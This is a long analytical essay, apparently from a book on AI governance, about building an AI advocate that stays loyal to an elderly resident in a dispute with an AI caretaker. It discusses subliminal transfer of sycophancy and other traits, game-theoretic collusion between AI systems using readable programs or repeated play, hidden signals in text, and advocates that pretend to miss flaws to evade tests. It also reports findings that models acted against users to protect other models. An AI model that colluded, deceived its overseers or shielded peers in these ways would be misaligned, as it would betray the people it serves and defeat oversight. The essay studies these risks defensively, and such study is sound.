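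*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports a more worrying result for an advocate. Training on certain selections from an existing collection of preference data made several different models more sycophantic, meaning readier to tell people what they want to hear, or more misaligned. Preference data consists of pairs of better and worse answers, from which a model learns what to prefer. An advocate with either trait would serve the woman badly.

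Researchers broadly agree that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that never mentions it, and that when the data is number lists, this works best if the models share a base. They disagree about the mechanism, and nobody knows how much passes between unrelated models in ordinary commercial training. Most experiments have used simple traits, such as a favourite animal. Deferring to a caretaker is more complicated, and Feng and colleagues consider it an open question which complex behaviours can pass this way.

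### Three ways to build the advocate

The cheapest design is to run the caretaker's own model with new instructions to take the woman's side. The only expense is computing time, and the advocate would be as capable as the caretaker. It would be of some use, since even a model reviewing its own work caught some of the planted errors in Song's experiment.

However, this design adds almost no independence. The advocate has the same weights as the caretaker, so it shares the caretaker's blind spots and dispositions. Giving it different instructions may only change which dispositions show. The wolf and owl experiments suggest that an advocate could pass every test under its own system prompt and still start deferring to the caretaker when something in the conversation changed. The caretaker's developer can also rewrite the advocate's instructions at any time.

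A second design keeps the caretaker's base model but has an outside body train it for loyalty. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt proposes mandatory interoperability, a rule that would make this possible. AI companies would have to let outsiders retrain all of a model's weights, rather than only write instructions for it. Independent inspectors would check that the access was genuine, or the companies would hand their weights to secure third parties that provided it. Many firms could then compete to offer the version most loyal to its user.

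Greenblatt compares this to telecoms, where regulators have separated networks from the services that run on them, and to Chromium, the software underneath many web browsers. The AI company would sell access as a commodity, without terms of service that gave it substantial control. He would keep narrow restrictions against misuse such as making bioweapons.

This costs more than new instructions, because someone has to pay for the training, secure facilities and inspections. But nobody has to build a model from scratch, and Greenblatt thinks the AI companies could earn roughly as much as before. The advocate would also keep most of the base model's ability. A commenter on his post points out that companies would still have more advanced AI than the public, even with public access to released models. If the caretaker ran on a newer, unreleased model, the woman's advocate would be less advanced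 from the start.

The commenter also doubts that retraining would help create representatives, because models are already trained to be helpful and a user can tell them about herself. But current assistants put their developer's rules above their user's wishes, and an outside trainer could change that order in a way a user's instructions can't.

The second design therefore offers a lot of independence of interest, provided the outside trainer is independent of the caretaker. It offers less protection from inherited dispositions. If the trainer starts from the base model, the advocate avoids whatever the caretaker picked up in later training but keeps whatever both got from the base. The trainer should also avoid training on the caretaker's outputs, even on unrelated subjects, because number lists carried traits best between models that shared a base. This may mean giving up the best examples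 available.

The third design, a model built from separate data and weights, is by far the most expensive. DeepSeek's often-quoted figure of $5.6 million for training a model is a poor guide, because the NSA, CISA and FBI say it leaves out the true cost of data the company obtained through distillation. A developer that wanted a separate lineage could not use distillation and would also have to keep AI-written text out of its data. Using only older text would help, but the model would then know little about recent events.

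The loss of ability could be large. Greenblatt thinks it would be very hard for open-source or locally built AI to compete with the big companies' models, and that forcing the companies to publish their most capable models would be dangerous. In return, the woman would get the most independent advocate of the three designs, since traits passed less easily between unrelated models in most of the number experiments. Its independence would still be incomplete, because the models in Kohli's panel made similar mistakes even when they came from different families, and an advocate that learned from human writing would share many of the caretaker's sources.

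The second design seems the best choice for arguing her case, because the third might be too weak to follow the caretaker's reasoning and the first is hardly independent. A small model with a separate lineage could still be useful alongside it for checking dates and counting the residents over seventy-five, where extra intelligence adds little. Any disagreement between the two would give a person a reason to look at the records.

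### Looking inside an advocate

Before the woman relies on an advocate, an inspector might try to find a bad disposition in its internal activity. Vo and colleagues could detect the hidden owl preference because they had the owl-loving models and knew which shift to look for. An inspector probably wouldn't have a comparable model that defers to a caretaker. The researchers also tried measures built from the original model alone, but these had weakened by the tenth generation, and even a meaningless comparison measure gave positive readings.

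Their experiment of adding a student's shift to the original model is more promising because it needs only the student and its base. If the advocate's developer disclosed the base model, an inspector could amplify the differences between the two and observe the resulting behaviour. But Vo and colleagues were looking for a single word, "owl", whereas training for loyalty changes many things at once, and an inspector would have to notice a slight willingness to give in among them.

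The inspector might also test for the wrong trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teacher models preferences for particular colours, animals and cities, and measured how the student models' preferences changed. In 75.3 per cent of 900 tests, some other preference increased more than the one the teacher had been given, and in 56.4 per cent a closely related preference did. For example, a teacher that liked emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. Similarly, an advocate could show no special liking for the caretaker and still have inherited an excessive respect for official records.

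Inspecting the training data avoids some of these problems. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes SALVE, a method that searches for an instruction that would explain the patterns in a dataset. It detected sycophancy and misalignment in the selected preference data, and almost always returned generic instructions for randomly chosen data. An inspector could use a similar method only if the developer handed over the data.

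*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has shifted from trying to explain models completely towards safety work that could help within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so an inspector who reads only an advocate's written reasoning will miss more. Tools that translate internal activity into text are improving, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

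These difficulties would be greater if someone had deliberately planted a loyalty to the caretaker and tried to hide it. Inspection is still worth doing, because finding a disposition like this is a good reason to retrain or replace the advocate. Finding none is much weaker evidence, especially if the inspector tested the advocate under only one system prompt. The tests should include long disputes with the caretaker, since that is when the woman needs her advocate to hold firm.

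## Whether AI systems would side with one another against humans

An advocate could pass every inspection and still work out, in the middle of the woman's case, that it would do better by cooperating with the caretaker than by opposing it. Two systems can collude in this way without an inherited disposition to do so, as long as both can gain from it. People who write about AI safety have disagreed for years about whether setting AI systems against each other would prevent collusion.

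### Brin's case for rivalry

David Brin, an astrophysicist and novelist, thinks people already know how to handle beings who are cleverer than them and possibly hostile. Someone who faces a brilliant lawyer in court, for example, hires a lawyer of her own. In Brin, Hanson and Godwin's *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?*, a collection of short essays, Brin proposes doing the same with AI by getting the systems to compete and encouraging them to point out faults in one another that no human would catch. He calls this reciprocal accountability, and thinks it has restrained powerful people better than any other method, though imperfectly.

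In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) argues that rivalry between AI systems can't work with AI as most people picture it. They imagine AI systems as the property of a few companies and governments, as something that spreads without boundaries, or as a single all-powerful ruler. For rivalry to work, he says, the most capable systems must have reasons to become distinct individuals. They must also earn rewards, such as memory, processing capacity or access to physical resources, for exposing their rivals' faults. Brin also thinks people should let systems that grow more capable and behave well reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, so that none becomes too big for the others to compete with. He admits that this last part could be tricky.

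He would also demand identification from any AI that offers people its services. This would matter to the woman because a caretaker could otherwise run ten "independent" advocates under different names and give her as many reassuring second opinions as she wanted.

In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brin expects some AI systems to cheat. He says an AI could easily divide itself into separate units but might find it hard to keep them truly competing, and that competition fails unless somebody makes rules for it. He hopes powerful AI systems will choose rivalry anyway, because open competition has been so good at finding errors. They might also conclude from the lack of visible alien civilisations that rule by a single power leads to stagnation. He presents this speculation with some self-mockery.

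The comparison with lawyers leaves out much of what keeps a lawyer loyal, such as the client's power to dismiss him and a court's power to punish him for betraying her. Even with those safeguards, a defence lawyer who meets the same prosecutor every week may be tempted to oppose him less forcefully, and an AI advocate might deal with the caretaker thousands of times a day. Somebody also has to hand out the memory and electricity that Brin proposes as rewards, and in the woman's region that could be the caretaker.

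### Yudkowsky's objection

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that schemes like Brin's stop working once AI systems can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, or even about what that code probably is.

Yudkowsky gives the example of one AI that designs tiny machines and another that checks the designs. The two secretly want quite different things, but the designer could still commit to sharing whatever it later gains with any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a reason to approve the design. Humans can't take part in the deal because they can't reason reliably about the code of such systems. Yudkowsky expects that in a world of twenty superintelligences and humanity, the twenty would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

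Giving AI systems different goals would not be enough to stop them from siding with one another against humans, because different goals are rarely opposite. Two systems that each want most of the world's computing power might prefer an even split to a fight in which people could switch them both off. They would have something to offer each other unless every gain for one were an equal loss for the other.

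### A game between the advocate and the caretaker

A simple game shows why it matters whether the systems can read each other's code. Suppose the advocate has found that the caretaker's records count residents who died as content, and the caretaker has found that the advocate exaggerated some clients' chances of success. An independent board follows Brin's advice by giving 2 units of computing power to a system that exposes the other's fault and taking 5 units from the system at fault. Each system must choose before it knows what the other has chosen, and for now each cares only about its own computing power.

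In this table, the advocate's result comes first and the caretaker's second.

| | Caretaker stays silent | Caretaker exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate stays silent | 0, 0 | −5, +2 |
| Advocate exposes | +2, −5 | −3, −3 |

If the caretaker stays silent, the advocate gets 2 by exposing it and 0 by staying silent. If the caretaker exposes the advocate, the advocate loses 3 by exposing it in return and 5 by staying silent. Exposing is 2 units better in both cases, and the same is true for the caretaker. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both systems would do better if both stayed silent, but even if they had promised to, each could gain 2 by breaking its promise. So both expose each other and lose 3, which protects the woman because she learns that the records are wrong.

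Now let each system hand its choice to a program that can read the other's program first. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games of this kind in *Program equilibrium* (2004). Both systems could submit the same program:

> If the other program is identical to this one, stay silent. Otherwise, expose.

The two programs match, so both stay silent and get 0. If the advocate submits any other program, the caretaker's program detects the difference and exposes the advocate, which then gets −3 at best. Neither system can do better by changing its program alone, so the silence is stable, and the woman never hears about the records. Two programs that always expose are stable too, so silence isn't guaranteed. Tennenholtz also proved that programs like these can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure by itself. Such outcomes can include deals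 that favour the stronger side.

Exact matching is fragile, since a single extra comma would break it. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and co-authors, including Yudkowsky, got around this with programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate with them. Nobody can prove anything of the kind about today's language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of weights that researchers only partly understand. But the reading doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose each system detects a plan to expose it with probability q, and never raises a false alarm. A system that secretly plans to expose the other can then expect

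−3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 5q.

Staying silent yields 0, so it is the better choice for a self-interested advocate whenever q is above 0.4. A caretaker could therefore keep such an advocate quiet even if it caught fewer than half of such plans.

The board could raise its reward for exposing faults. At 4 units, the two systems stay silent only if q is above 0.8. Above 5 units, they never stay silent, because exposing the other system leaves each one better off even if the other does the same. But with a reward that large, the two systems could gain steadily by committing small faults and reporting each other for them.

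Loyalty protects the woman better than a higher reward does. Suppose the advocate values her keeping the house at v units, and exposing the records would save it. Even if the caretaker retaliates, the advocate gets v − 3, which beats the 0 from joint silence whenever v is more than 3. The advocate would then expose the records even if the caretaker's program were perfectly readable. In his argument, Yudkowsky assumes that training has failed to give the systems the goals people intended, so much depends on whether the advocate's loyalty training worked. A loyal advocate might still accept a narrower deal in which the woman keeps her house and the advocate says nothing about the records, which would be bad for everyone else in them.

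### Drexler's reply

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems. He argued this in a 2019 report and again in a 2022 post, *Applying superintelligence without collusion*. He claims only that some arrangements of AI systems would resist collusion, which is enough to refute the view that very capable systems inevitably collude.

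His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adapts the 2019 version and lists six conditions that tend to disrupt collusion:

- There are many systems.
- Collusion fails unless all of them join.
- They have different histories or opposed objectives.
- Information can pass between them only through limited channels.
- Each decision is a single move, and the systems see little of what the others do.
- They lack shared knowledge of their circumstances.

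Drexler thinks ordinary good engineering would produce most of these. A team that wants reliable answers has reason to use several different systems to make proposals and others to look for faults in those proposals. It would also use fixed models that don't remember earlier questions.

But he is writing about systems that answer people's questions, and he assumes those people control what information the systems receive. The woman's advocate has to work in surroundings the caretaker controls.

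Communication between the advocate and the caretaker would be very hard to limit, since the advocate has to talk to the caretaker and the caretaker may run the network. People could insist that the two communicate only in writing and in public, but ordinary-looking text can carry hidden signals.

The two systems would also rarely face just a single decision, because the caretaker would meet the same advocate system in case after case. Repetition can keep both sides silent even if neither can read the other's program. In the game, a system that exposes the other gains 2 now but loses 3 in every later round if the other retaliates from then on. If the chance of another round is always 40 per cent, the expected number of later rounds is 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds, and the expected loss is 2, which equals the gain. If the chance is any higher, each system does better on average by staying silent.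 The advocate's operator could have a fresh copy, with no memory of past disputes, check the records. But that copy would also have no information about the woman, so she would still need the copy that has it to argue her case.

The caretaker would also know far more than the advocate. If it hosts the advocate's computers, it could copy the advocate and run it through thousands of invented disputes to learn when it gives in. The advocate would see only the code that the caretaker chose to show it, and couldn't confirm that this code was actually running. This makes Tennenholtz's kind of silence harder to achieve, because each side has to trust the code it reads. But a caretaker with so much control would hardly need to collude with the advocate. It could coerce the advocate instead, by slowing down the advocate's computers until it dropped the case.

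Having many advocates helps only if they differ from one another. If a thousand households have a thousand advocates that are all copies of one model, an offer that wins over one will probably win over the rest. One honest advocate may be enough to stop the collusion if it reports something anyone can check, such as a record that lists a resident as content a month after her death. But if the dispute is about whether the region needs the land, the caretaker can dismiss one dissenter among a thousand.

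Different histories and objectives would survive best, because developers build them in before the advocate meets the caretaker, and they last as long as the caretaker can't retrain the advocate. Rewards for exposing the caretaker, which Brin relies on, are much weaker. In the game, the caretaker loses 5 units if it is exposed, so it could offer a self-interested advocate 4 to stay silent, well above the 2 the board offers.

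Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when a few very capable systems can deal freely with each other, and Drexler's when there are many varied systems in an environment people have designed. One advocate facing one caretaker looks much more like the case Yudkowsky worries about.

### Do AI systems already favour one another?

An advocate could also favour the caretaker without making a deal with it. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models prefer items described by a language model. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write alternatives. The same models then read each pair of descriptions twice, once in each order, and chose which product, paper or film to recommend.

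When GPT-4 had written the alternative, the models chose it more often than people did: 89 per cent of the time compared with 36 per cent for products, 78 compared with 61 for papers, and 70 compared with 58 for films. With GPT-3.5's film summaries, there was almost no gap between models and people. The human comparison is the weakest part of the study because it relied on only 13 research assistants.

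In a letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that the models might be responding to style or to better writing, rather than to who wrote it. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that they had counted as bias only the amount by which the models' preference exceeded people's. They added that if a model treats polished prose as evidence of a better product, human writers lose out whatever the cause. That seems right, but preferring a certain style is very different from siding with other AI systems against humans.

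Żatuchin's later analysis of the same data, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), supports the explanation based on style. Żatuchin tested whether each model favoured its own writing in particular. On average, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than the general pattern predicted, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so the true figure could be zero. An effect of 5 points would almost certainly have shown up in the data. Other studies that Żatuchin cites found that judges favoured models from their own family by about 3 to 12 points. All five models in the data are from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the original experiment with current ones.

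This preference could help or harm the woman. A letter from her advocate might impress the caretaker more than one she wrote herself, which would be unfair to any neighbour without an advocate. But the same preference would lead her advocate to favour the caretaker's fluent report over the woman's own rambling account of life in the house.

Models also respond to being told who is speaking. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) gave 12 models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time when the participants were unlabelled and 17.4 per cent when they were labelled as AI assistants. Labelling them as human made no significant difference. Models also followed participants who shared their meaningless team colour 16.4 per cent of the time, compared with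 4.2 per cent for those of the other colour. They therefore seem to side with whatever group the instructions assign them to, more than with AI systems in particular. When the models reasoned before answering, they switched less often and most of the group effects disappeared.

In other experiments, models favoured humans. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that AI judges of literary style chose AI-written passages about half the time when the passages were unlabelled, 39.6 per cent of the time when labels correctly named an AI as the author, and 62.7 per cent when labels wrongly named a human. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, found both tendencies in the same eight models. The models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when they saw ten predictions from each and had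 to bet on one, they chose the algorithm too often, even when it had the worse record.

More worryingly, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reported that leading models sometimes acted against their user's goals to protect another model, though no one had asked them to.

### Collusion, fellow-feeling and shared error

Suppose the woman's advocate reads records that count dead people as contented and doesn't mention it to her. She can't tell from its silence what went wrong, and the remedy depends on the cause.

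If the advocate is colluding, it has noticed the flaw and is keeping quiet because it expects something in return. People can respond by making it less rewarding to keep quiet. Someone other than the caretaker could reward the advocate for reporting flaws, the two systems could have fewer private exchanges, and a copy of the advocate that will never deal with the caretaker again could repeat the check.

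Fellow-feeling means that the advocate gives the caretaker the benefit of the doubt because the caretaker is an AI or writes like one, whether or not the advocate feels anything. Blocking messages between the systems would not help, because the favouritism doesn't depend on them. Buying the advocate from another company might not help either, since models from four developers all favoured model-written prose. The advocate's developer would do better to train against the habit and design the system to limit its effect. For example, a program could remove the names from both sides' claims and rewrite them in the same plain style before the advocate compares them, and the advocate could reason through the evidence before reaching a view.

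If the advocate and the care system share an error, the advocate won't detect the flaw, and rewarding it for reporting flaws won't change that. The remedy is to train the two systems on different data or to use a conventional program to compare the dates.

If an advocate fails to report a flaw in the caretaker's work, an investigator could look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the advocate reports the flaw once the caretaker's name and style are removed, fellow-feeling is the likely explanation. If it reports the flaw only when the reward rises or the caretaker can't retaliate, collusion is more likely. However, a capable advocate that was colluding might recognise these tests and pretend it had missed the flaw. The investigator could then put the same flaw into the records of an unrelated organisation. If the advocate reports it there every time but never in the caretaker's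 records, it can't plausibly claim to be unable to spot that kind of flaw.

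## Who appoints, pays and instructs the advocate

Anyone with enough access to run such tests on an advocate could probably also retrain it or switch it off, so the woman's case would depend on that person's honesty as well as the advocate's. At least five powers matter: choosing the advocate, paying for its computing, instructing it, updating it and dismissing it. A caretaker that held any one of them could defeat her case.

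### What a caretaker could do with each power

Suppose the caretaker AI may choose a person's advocate from twenty that outside firms have built honestly. Each has, independently, a one in ten chance of having accidentally picked up a habit of giving in during long disputes. The chance that at least one of them has the habit is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If the caretaker can run practice disputes, it can find such an advocate, if there is one, and appoint it. An inspector at the firm that built it would find only honest work, because nobody has bribed anyone or altered the advocate.

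A caretaker AI that pays for an advocate's computing can ration it. It could cut the advocate's allowance in the week before a client's appeal is due, when the advocate needs to read several hundred old case files, and blame a shortage. It could also give every advocate the same allowance, which looks fair, but set it too low to produce much more than a form letter.

Whoever instructs the advocate can undermine it with a single instruction that looks harmless. For example, the advocate might be told to "represent the resident, and treat published forecasts as accurate," apparently to save time. But the caretaker publishes the forecast that the resident will be content in the apartment, so her advocate could no longer challenge the main evidence against her.

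An update can change how the advocate behaves while its name, voice and memories of her stay the same. She could refuse all updates, but her advocate would then fall further behind a caretaker that keeps improving. It would be safer to keep the old version running until someone has compared both versions' results on the same cases.

Dismissing the advocate would hurt her most just before a hearing, because a replacement would have to learn about the neighbour and the grave from the beginning. The caretaker might never need to dismiss it, because even a perfectly loyal advocate that expected dismissal after a strong objection might decide that a mild letter was better for her than having no advocate.

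### Agents that platforms control and agents that users control

For commercial AI, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) similarly distinguish a platform agent, which serves the powerful company that controls it, such as Amazon or Google, from an "agent advocate", which is controlled by its user and acts only in the user's interests. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, they prefer advocates to run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

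They compare intermediaries on three scales: whether the intermediary represents one side or mediates between two, whose interests it advances, and how much it controls what the parties can do. A good lawyer represents one client and advances that client's interests. Today's platforms mediate between buyers and sellers, take a commission and set the rules. An advocate could become more like a platform without changing owners. For example, if the caretaker accepted complaints only through the advocate, the advocate would decide which ones the caretaker received.

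Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to win by default because the platforms already have the users and the data. An agent that has learned someone's habits over several years is also hard to leave. They propose three measures to change this.

One option is public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own. Public computing would reduce the control a company gets from paying to run an advocate. Published weights would reduce the control it gets from updating the model, since it can't alter a copy that somebody else holds. Small firms could build advocates on closed models from suppliers such as OpenAI or Anthropic, but Kapoor and colleagues consider this too fragile because the supplier might change its strategy.

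Another is open standards. Shared protocols would let agents from different makers communicate, and credentials would show which model an agent runs on and who is responsible for its actions. Clearinghouses would check dealings between agents for fraud and collusion.

The last is market regulation, which would stop platforms from blocking outside agents and ensure that users could take their data elsewhere. The woman could then move her advocate's knowledge of her to a replacement, so dismissing the advocate would be less damaging.

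Kapoor and colleagues concede that the firms that build agent advocates would face the same temptations as the platforms and might later become platforms themselves. They also note that earlier attempts to decentralise digital technology have often failed.

Most of their programme needs a government. Market regulation would stop working once nobody could fine or sue the companies. It also depends largely on users being able to leave, and the woman has no other caretaker to go to. Public computing would last only as long as somebody paid for it and kept the caretaker out of it.

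Standards could last a little longer, because an agent can refuse to deal with any agent that lacks a credential without needing a court. This would protect her in her advocate's dealings with the neighbours' advocates, but not against a caretaker that needs nothing from her advocate, since the refusal would not affect it.

Published weights would last longest. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, so a library or a neighbour could keep running her advocate. Whoever ran it would still need electricity and working machines, and Kapoor and colleagues thought in 2025 that capable agents would be too demanding for personal devices for some time. The stored model would also stop improving. People would have to take all three measures while they still had authority, and afterwards could rely only on the copies and hardware they had set aside.

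### Letting people choose

If the residents of her region appoint the advocate, it can tell the caretaker whom it speaks for and on what terms. Betrayal is also easier to spot if they publish the advocate's mandate before any dispute. If the mandate is to defend people who want to stay in their homes, anyone can see that a letter recommending the apartment violates it.

But the caretaker could sway the residents' choice by talking to them first. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal before and after chatting by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes. The AI moved them 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. The debaters included four world champions, had spent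 about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Across the first two experiments, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders.

People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

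The participants were volunteers talking to strangers, and none was choosing an advocate. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems might sway the people who audit them, but they didn't test this.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Residents could therefore limit the caretaker to a few short statements before a vote. The same finding shows how much rationing the advocate's computing could weaken the woman's case, since an advocate slowed to human speed might argue no better than a good human debater.

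The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. Residents could require two votes, ten months apart, before appointing or dismissing an advocate. A caretaker that had won them over in a single conversation would have lost most of its influence by the second vote. But a caretaker that runs the buses and the clinic talks to residents every day, so it could renew its influence between votes.

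Residents who resist persuasion may still be unable to judge the candidates. Every advocate will sound loyal in an interview, and few people could tell a good objection to the caretaker's forecast from a bad one. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a workshop on certifying loyal agents for shoppers. Participants considered giving the job to Consumer Reports, a new professional association or a movement like B Corp, which certifies companies. They disagreed about whether to grade loyalty on three levels or set a single pass mark.

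With a certificate, residents would have to judge one certifier instead of twenty advocates. That is easier, but the caretaker would then have to persuade only one small body rather than thousands of people. Planted errors, like those in Song's experiment, could help because residents don't need to understand the records to count how many errors each candidate finds.

### Choosing once or many times

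People may get only one real chance to choose an advocate before they lose the power to make a caretaker accept their choice. Choosing early helps because the AI systems of the time are less persuasive and still need people's consent. But people who choose early can't know what later disputes will be about. If the region had appointed its advocate when the woman was sixty, the mandate might have covered pensions and medical care but not land, and she might have no way to amend it now.

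Repeated appointments let people correct such mistakes, but they also give the caretaker more chances to get its own candidate chosen. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding each time. Over twenty appointments, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the next vote can undo the damage, this risk is tolerable, because the caretaker's candidate would hold the post for one term in twenty on average. If that candidate can influence the next vote, for example by advising residents on whom to choose, one success could give the caretaker permanent control of the post.

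A single early appointment with the same 5 per cent risk looks much safer, but residents couldn't replace a weak advocate they had chosen in good faith. Repeated appointments seem better as long as the current advocate has no say in choosing the next one. Residents could write the mandate early and vote regularly on who carries it out. They could also have several advocates with overlapping terms, so that no single vote replaces them all. They would have to take every vote seriously, because they might not know which would be the last one a caretaker respected.

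### Capturing the supplier

Someone also has to supply the advocates people choose from. A comment under Greenblatt's *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* describes how a government could take over a central supplier of personal representatives. The government would insist, "in a way that sounds surface-level reasonable", that every representative obey the law first, and could then rewrite the law whenever it liked. This would let it control the representatives without changing the supplier's staff or training methods. If the woman lived under such a government, a new law declaring her road a development zone would end her advocate's opposition.

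The commenter who replied that the powerful are not a single group notes that even a president has to win support inside and outside his own party. If several groups have capable AI, he says, many will be "competing to corrupt it, or shore it up". He doesn't promise that the defenders will win, and he thinks public spending of any kind tends to attract middlemen who live off it.

This is a fair description of politics today, but the arrangement depends on several powers of similar strength, each with something to lose if another captures the supplier. Two caretakers that want the same land might guard the supplier against each other. A single caretaker that runs the whole region has no rival to stop it from capturing the supplier, and two that collude wouldn't stop each other.

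Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier can gain influence even when everyone has equal access to the best AI, because it can decide which positions its models will argue for. A supplier could give everyone on the woman's road an advocate that argues very well about rent and repairs but only weakly against removal. The neighbours wouldn't discover the problem by comparing their advocates, because all of them would have the same weakness.

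Greenblatt's plan to let outside firms retrain the big companies' models would mean that advocates came from many suppliers. A caretaker AI would have to gain control of many firms to control how advocates receive their instructions and updates. But all of those firms would need access to the models' weights, and if the caretaker owned the machines that hold the weights, it could cut them all off at once.

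### Several paymasters

An advocate is harder to capture when several bodies share its cost. If ten bodies each pay a tenth of its computing bill, the advocate can lose any one of them and keep 90 per cent of its capacity. Suppose the caretaker must win over at least six of the ten to capture the advocate, and has a 30 per cent chance with each. If the ten decide independently, its chance of success is about 5 per cent, compared with 30 per cent against a single funder. But an argument that persuades one body may well persuade the others, which would raise the caretaker's chance above 5 per cent.

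But funders usually want something for their money. Economists call it *common agency* when several principals separately try to influence one agent. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) models an agent that cares only about its total reward, so each principal can cancel what the others offer and then add terms of its own. Suppose a residents' fund promises the firm that runs the advocate 10 units if the woman keeps her house, and another backer, which wants the land for a hospital, promises 10 units if she leaves. The firm earns the same either way and has no financial reason to try hard for her.

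Bernheim and Whinston proved that the principals together always pay as little as possible for whatever the agent ends up doing, though the agent may still do the wrong thing. If the principals can't observe the agent's work directly, and this would leave them worse off even if they cooperated, they generally lose more by acting separately.

Dixit, in *The Making of Economic Policy*, brought this kind of analysis to government. According to Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, Dixit used common agency to explain why public agencies typically have weak financial incentives. A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the advocate's firm receives a share *b* of the value it produces for its backers. A larger share makes it work harder, but luck affects the results too, so a larger share also means more risk, and the backers have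 to compensate the firm for that. If *n* backers set their terms separately, and *k* measures how costly the risk is, the total share comes to

b = 1 / (1 + n × k).

With k at 0.5, the firm gets 67 per cent of the value if it has one backer, 29 per cent if it has five and 17 per cent if it has ten. A backer that raises its bonus must cover all the extra risk, while the others share the benefit of the firm's harder work. An advocate whose only aim is to help the woman needs no bonus, but a bonus may affect how much computing the firm gives her case.

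Dixit, Grossman and Helpman proved a more optimistic result in *Common Agency and Coordination*. The agent takes an efficient action when everyone is fully informed and each principal's offers reflect what the outcomes are really worth to it. But efficiency might not protect the woman. An action is efficient if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse, so moving her out could be efficient because stopping the move would leave the hospital's backers worse off.

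Backers who all want the same thing may still fail to watch the advocate. Gailmard modelled two legislative bodies that oversee one agency and learn from each other's audits. Suppose instead that ten backers oversee an advocate, and that an audit costs 6 units and is worth 4 to each of them. The audit is worth 40 in total, but no backer will spend 6 to gain 4, so each waits for another to do it. In Gailmard's model, a better method of auditing can even leave the two bodies worse off, because it makes waiting for the other's audit more attractive. His model also includes private rewards for the auditor, such as good publicity for exposing waste, so it might help to let the backer that pays for an audit take the credit.

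### Several people giving instructions

Sharing the power to instruct causes other problems. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people, doesn't know what each of them wants, and learns by watching what they do. A person who shares the robot may do better by misleading it, whereas a sole principal has every reason to teach it honestly.

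In a simulation of two people on a small grid, the second person did best by acting honestly when the first person's goals were similar. When the first person wanted something quite different, the second could do better by taking a route that misrepresented their own goals. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on voting rules also applies to robots that infer people's goals by watching them, if people care much more about what the robot will do later than about their own actions while it watches.

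On the woman's road, a neighbour who would take a good offer could tell a shared advocate that leaving would kill him, so that it spends its time on his plot instead of hers. Fickinger and colleagues reduce this temptation by making people live with the results of their actions while the robot is learning, so that pretending has a downside for them. In a follow-up paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) describe a method of this kind that makes honesty the best strategy whatever the others do, without letting one person decide or limiting the choice to two outcomes.

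The advocate could apply the idea by giving more weight to residents who have turned down real offers. This would favour richer residents, who can better afford to refuse money. The method would not work at all on a caretaker that was one of the principals, because a caretaker could bear the losses from almost any pretence.

Many bodies can therefore pay for the advocate, but only the woman should instruct it. The payments should be fixed in advance and be the same whether she wins or loses, because a payer that rewards one result is in effect instructing the advocate to pursue it.

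### When one of the principals is an AI

Suppose the caretaker still demands a say in return for providing the computers, and the advocate initially gives the caretaker's interests and the woman's equal weight. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) showed that such an arrangement can become very unequal without anyone breaking the agreement. An earlier paper, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), also dealt with these shifting priorities.

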